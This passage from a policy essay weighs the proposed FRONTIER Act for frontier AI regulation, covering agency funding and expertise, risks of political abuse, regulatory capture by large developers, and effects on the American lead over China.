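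The FRONTIER Act does little about this. Its fees cover only the cost of registration, and it lets the Under Secretary form expert panels only to advise on assessors' licenses. Congress could restore the $100 million a year that an earlier draft authorized for the testing center by charging each of about five very large developers $20 million a year. Each would pay $60 million over three years, or 0.6 percent of the $10 billion that a developer must spend on AI to enter that tier.

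Money wouldn't close the whole gap, but an agency needs less expertise to answer a narrow question, as the center did when it compared Claude Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June. Anthropic had every reason to cooperate then, so the episode doesn't show how the center would handle a company that wanted to hide something. A prudent approach would phase in the powers, starting with inspection and emergency orders, and require approval before release only once the agency has enough reviewers.

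### Political abuse

The fear that officials would use these powers against their enemies is well founded. A federal judge found that the government retaliated against Anthropic this year, though an appeals court saw a related action as a contract dispute. Sacks worries about abuse by Democrats. On a podcast released November 7, he predicted that they would require federal approval for frontier models and withhold it until developers dealt with "disinformation and misinformation."

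Officials can also use their powers to do favors for companies. Lau and colleagues summarize reporting by the *New York Times* that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry is new and may find nothing, but the FRONTIER Act would give any Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a model.

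Supporters can reply that officials acted against Anthropic under old statutes that required little explanation. Section 8's hearings and court review would make it harder for officials to sustain a pretext, and the exclusivity clause would make it harder to bypass those safeguards. The definition of catastrophic risk also helps guard against censorship because it covers weapons, certain crimes committed by a model and loss of control, but not a chatbot's opinions about vaccines.

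That answer is weaker for an approval requirement, because an official can do a lot of damage just by delaying. Senate negotiators want the government to have power to block the release of unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Such a law would need a fixed deadline and an express ban on considering a model's political views. The June draft ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), but a study would only document abuse, not stop it.

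Congress could also require both the Secretary and the Under Secretary to sign any emergency order. The president could have both dismissed for refusing, but that would probably draw public attention. When President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate in October 1973, the attorney general resigned and the deputy refused before a third official carried out the order. The uproar hastened Nixon's resignation. Requiring a second signature might delay a justified order by a few hours, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

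### Rules that suit the incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI on November 30. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of their column, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs it would impose, but that those costs don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Some on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

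Sacks's argument has some historical support. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states from 1938 to 1978, and in that time it let no new company join the major carriers. President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that might bankrupt them. They may do so because they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

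The cost argument is weak against most of the FRONTIER Act. A developer needs a safety framework and an auditor only after spending $1 billion on AI in three years. Even if compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be at most 3 percent of the developer's AI spending. Most startups will never train a model near the computing threshold.

Sacks's point about custom models is stronger, because the bill counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later fine-tuning. A small software company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it for hospitals could count as a frontier developer, even though its own work took one computer a few days. If it adapted ten models a year, it might have to publish ten reports. A court might decide that the company hadn't really trained the model, but a startup can't easily afford to litigate the question. European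 Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. Congress could copy that rule but make an exception for anyone who removes a model's safeguards, which a small company can also do cheaply.

Industry can also capture a regulator through the people who write and apply the rules. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and a senior official might hope to work for a developer later. The FRONTIER Act has Congress's auditor report each year on whether the licensed assessors are independent of the industry, but it requires nothing similar for the regulator. Disclosing officials' meetings with developers and lengthening the wait before they can take industry jobs would help, although a long wait would also deter some of the experts the agency needs.

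None of this proves that Amodei's motives are commercial. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he considers Anthropic's own six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to start with itself. But a sincere developer can still propose rules that happen to suit it, so Congress should judge the proposed rules on their merits.

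### The lead over China

Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American developers and let China catch up. Sacks said of mandatory testing, "China's gonna win if we do this," according to Freedom Bunker. If the most capable models confer military power, the United States could be worse off with a safer AI industry that has fallen behind China's.

A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on whether it delays developers once or slows them permanently. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. A one-time delay of two months would leave them seven months ahead. But if a rule halved their rate of progress while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear in a year and a half. Audits and incident reports would barely affect the pace. Amodei's waiting period could slow it, because the wait might recur with each large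 jump in ability.

Even that example is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would slow down somewhat too. They have also kept making progress despite regulation at home. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, mainly to control political content.

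Washington has other ways to protect its lead. Amodei would combine his safety rules with a ban on shipping advanced chips to China and on remote access to data centers from there. The Trump administration has been less strict. Licensing records show that by May 11 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with the view that the lead is too valuable to risk by imposing safety rules. Some safety rules would help preserve the lead. For example, a requirement to secure model weights would make it harder for China to steal what Quillon took two years to build.

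The objection remains serious against a long waiting period. Congress could let officials shorten the wait when they have evidence that a Chinese developer is about to catch up. The law would have to define that evidence fairly strictly, because every developer that wanted a shorter wait would claim that Chinese competitors were close behind.
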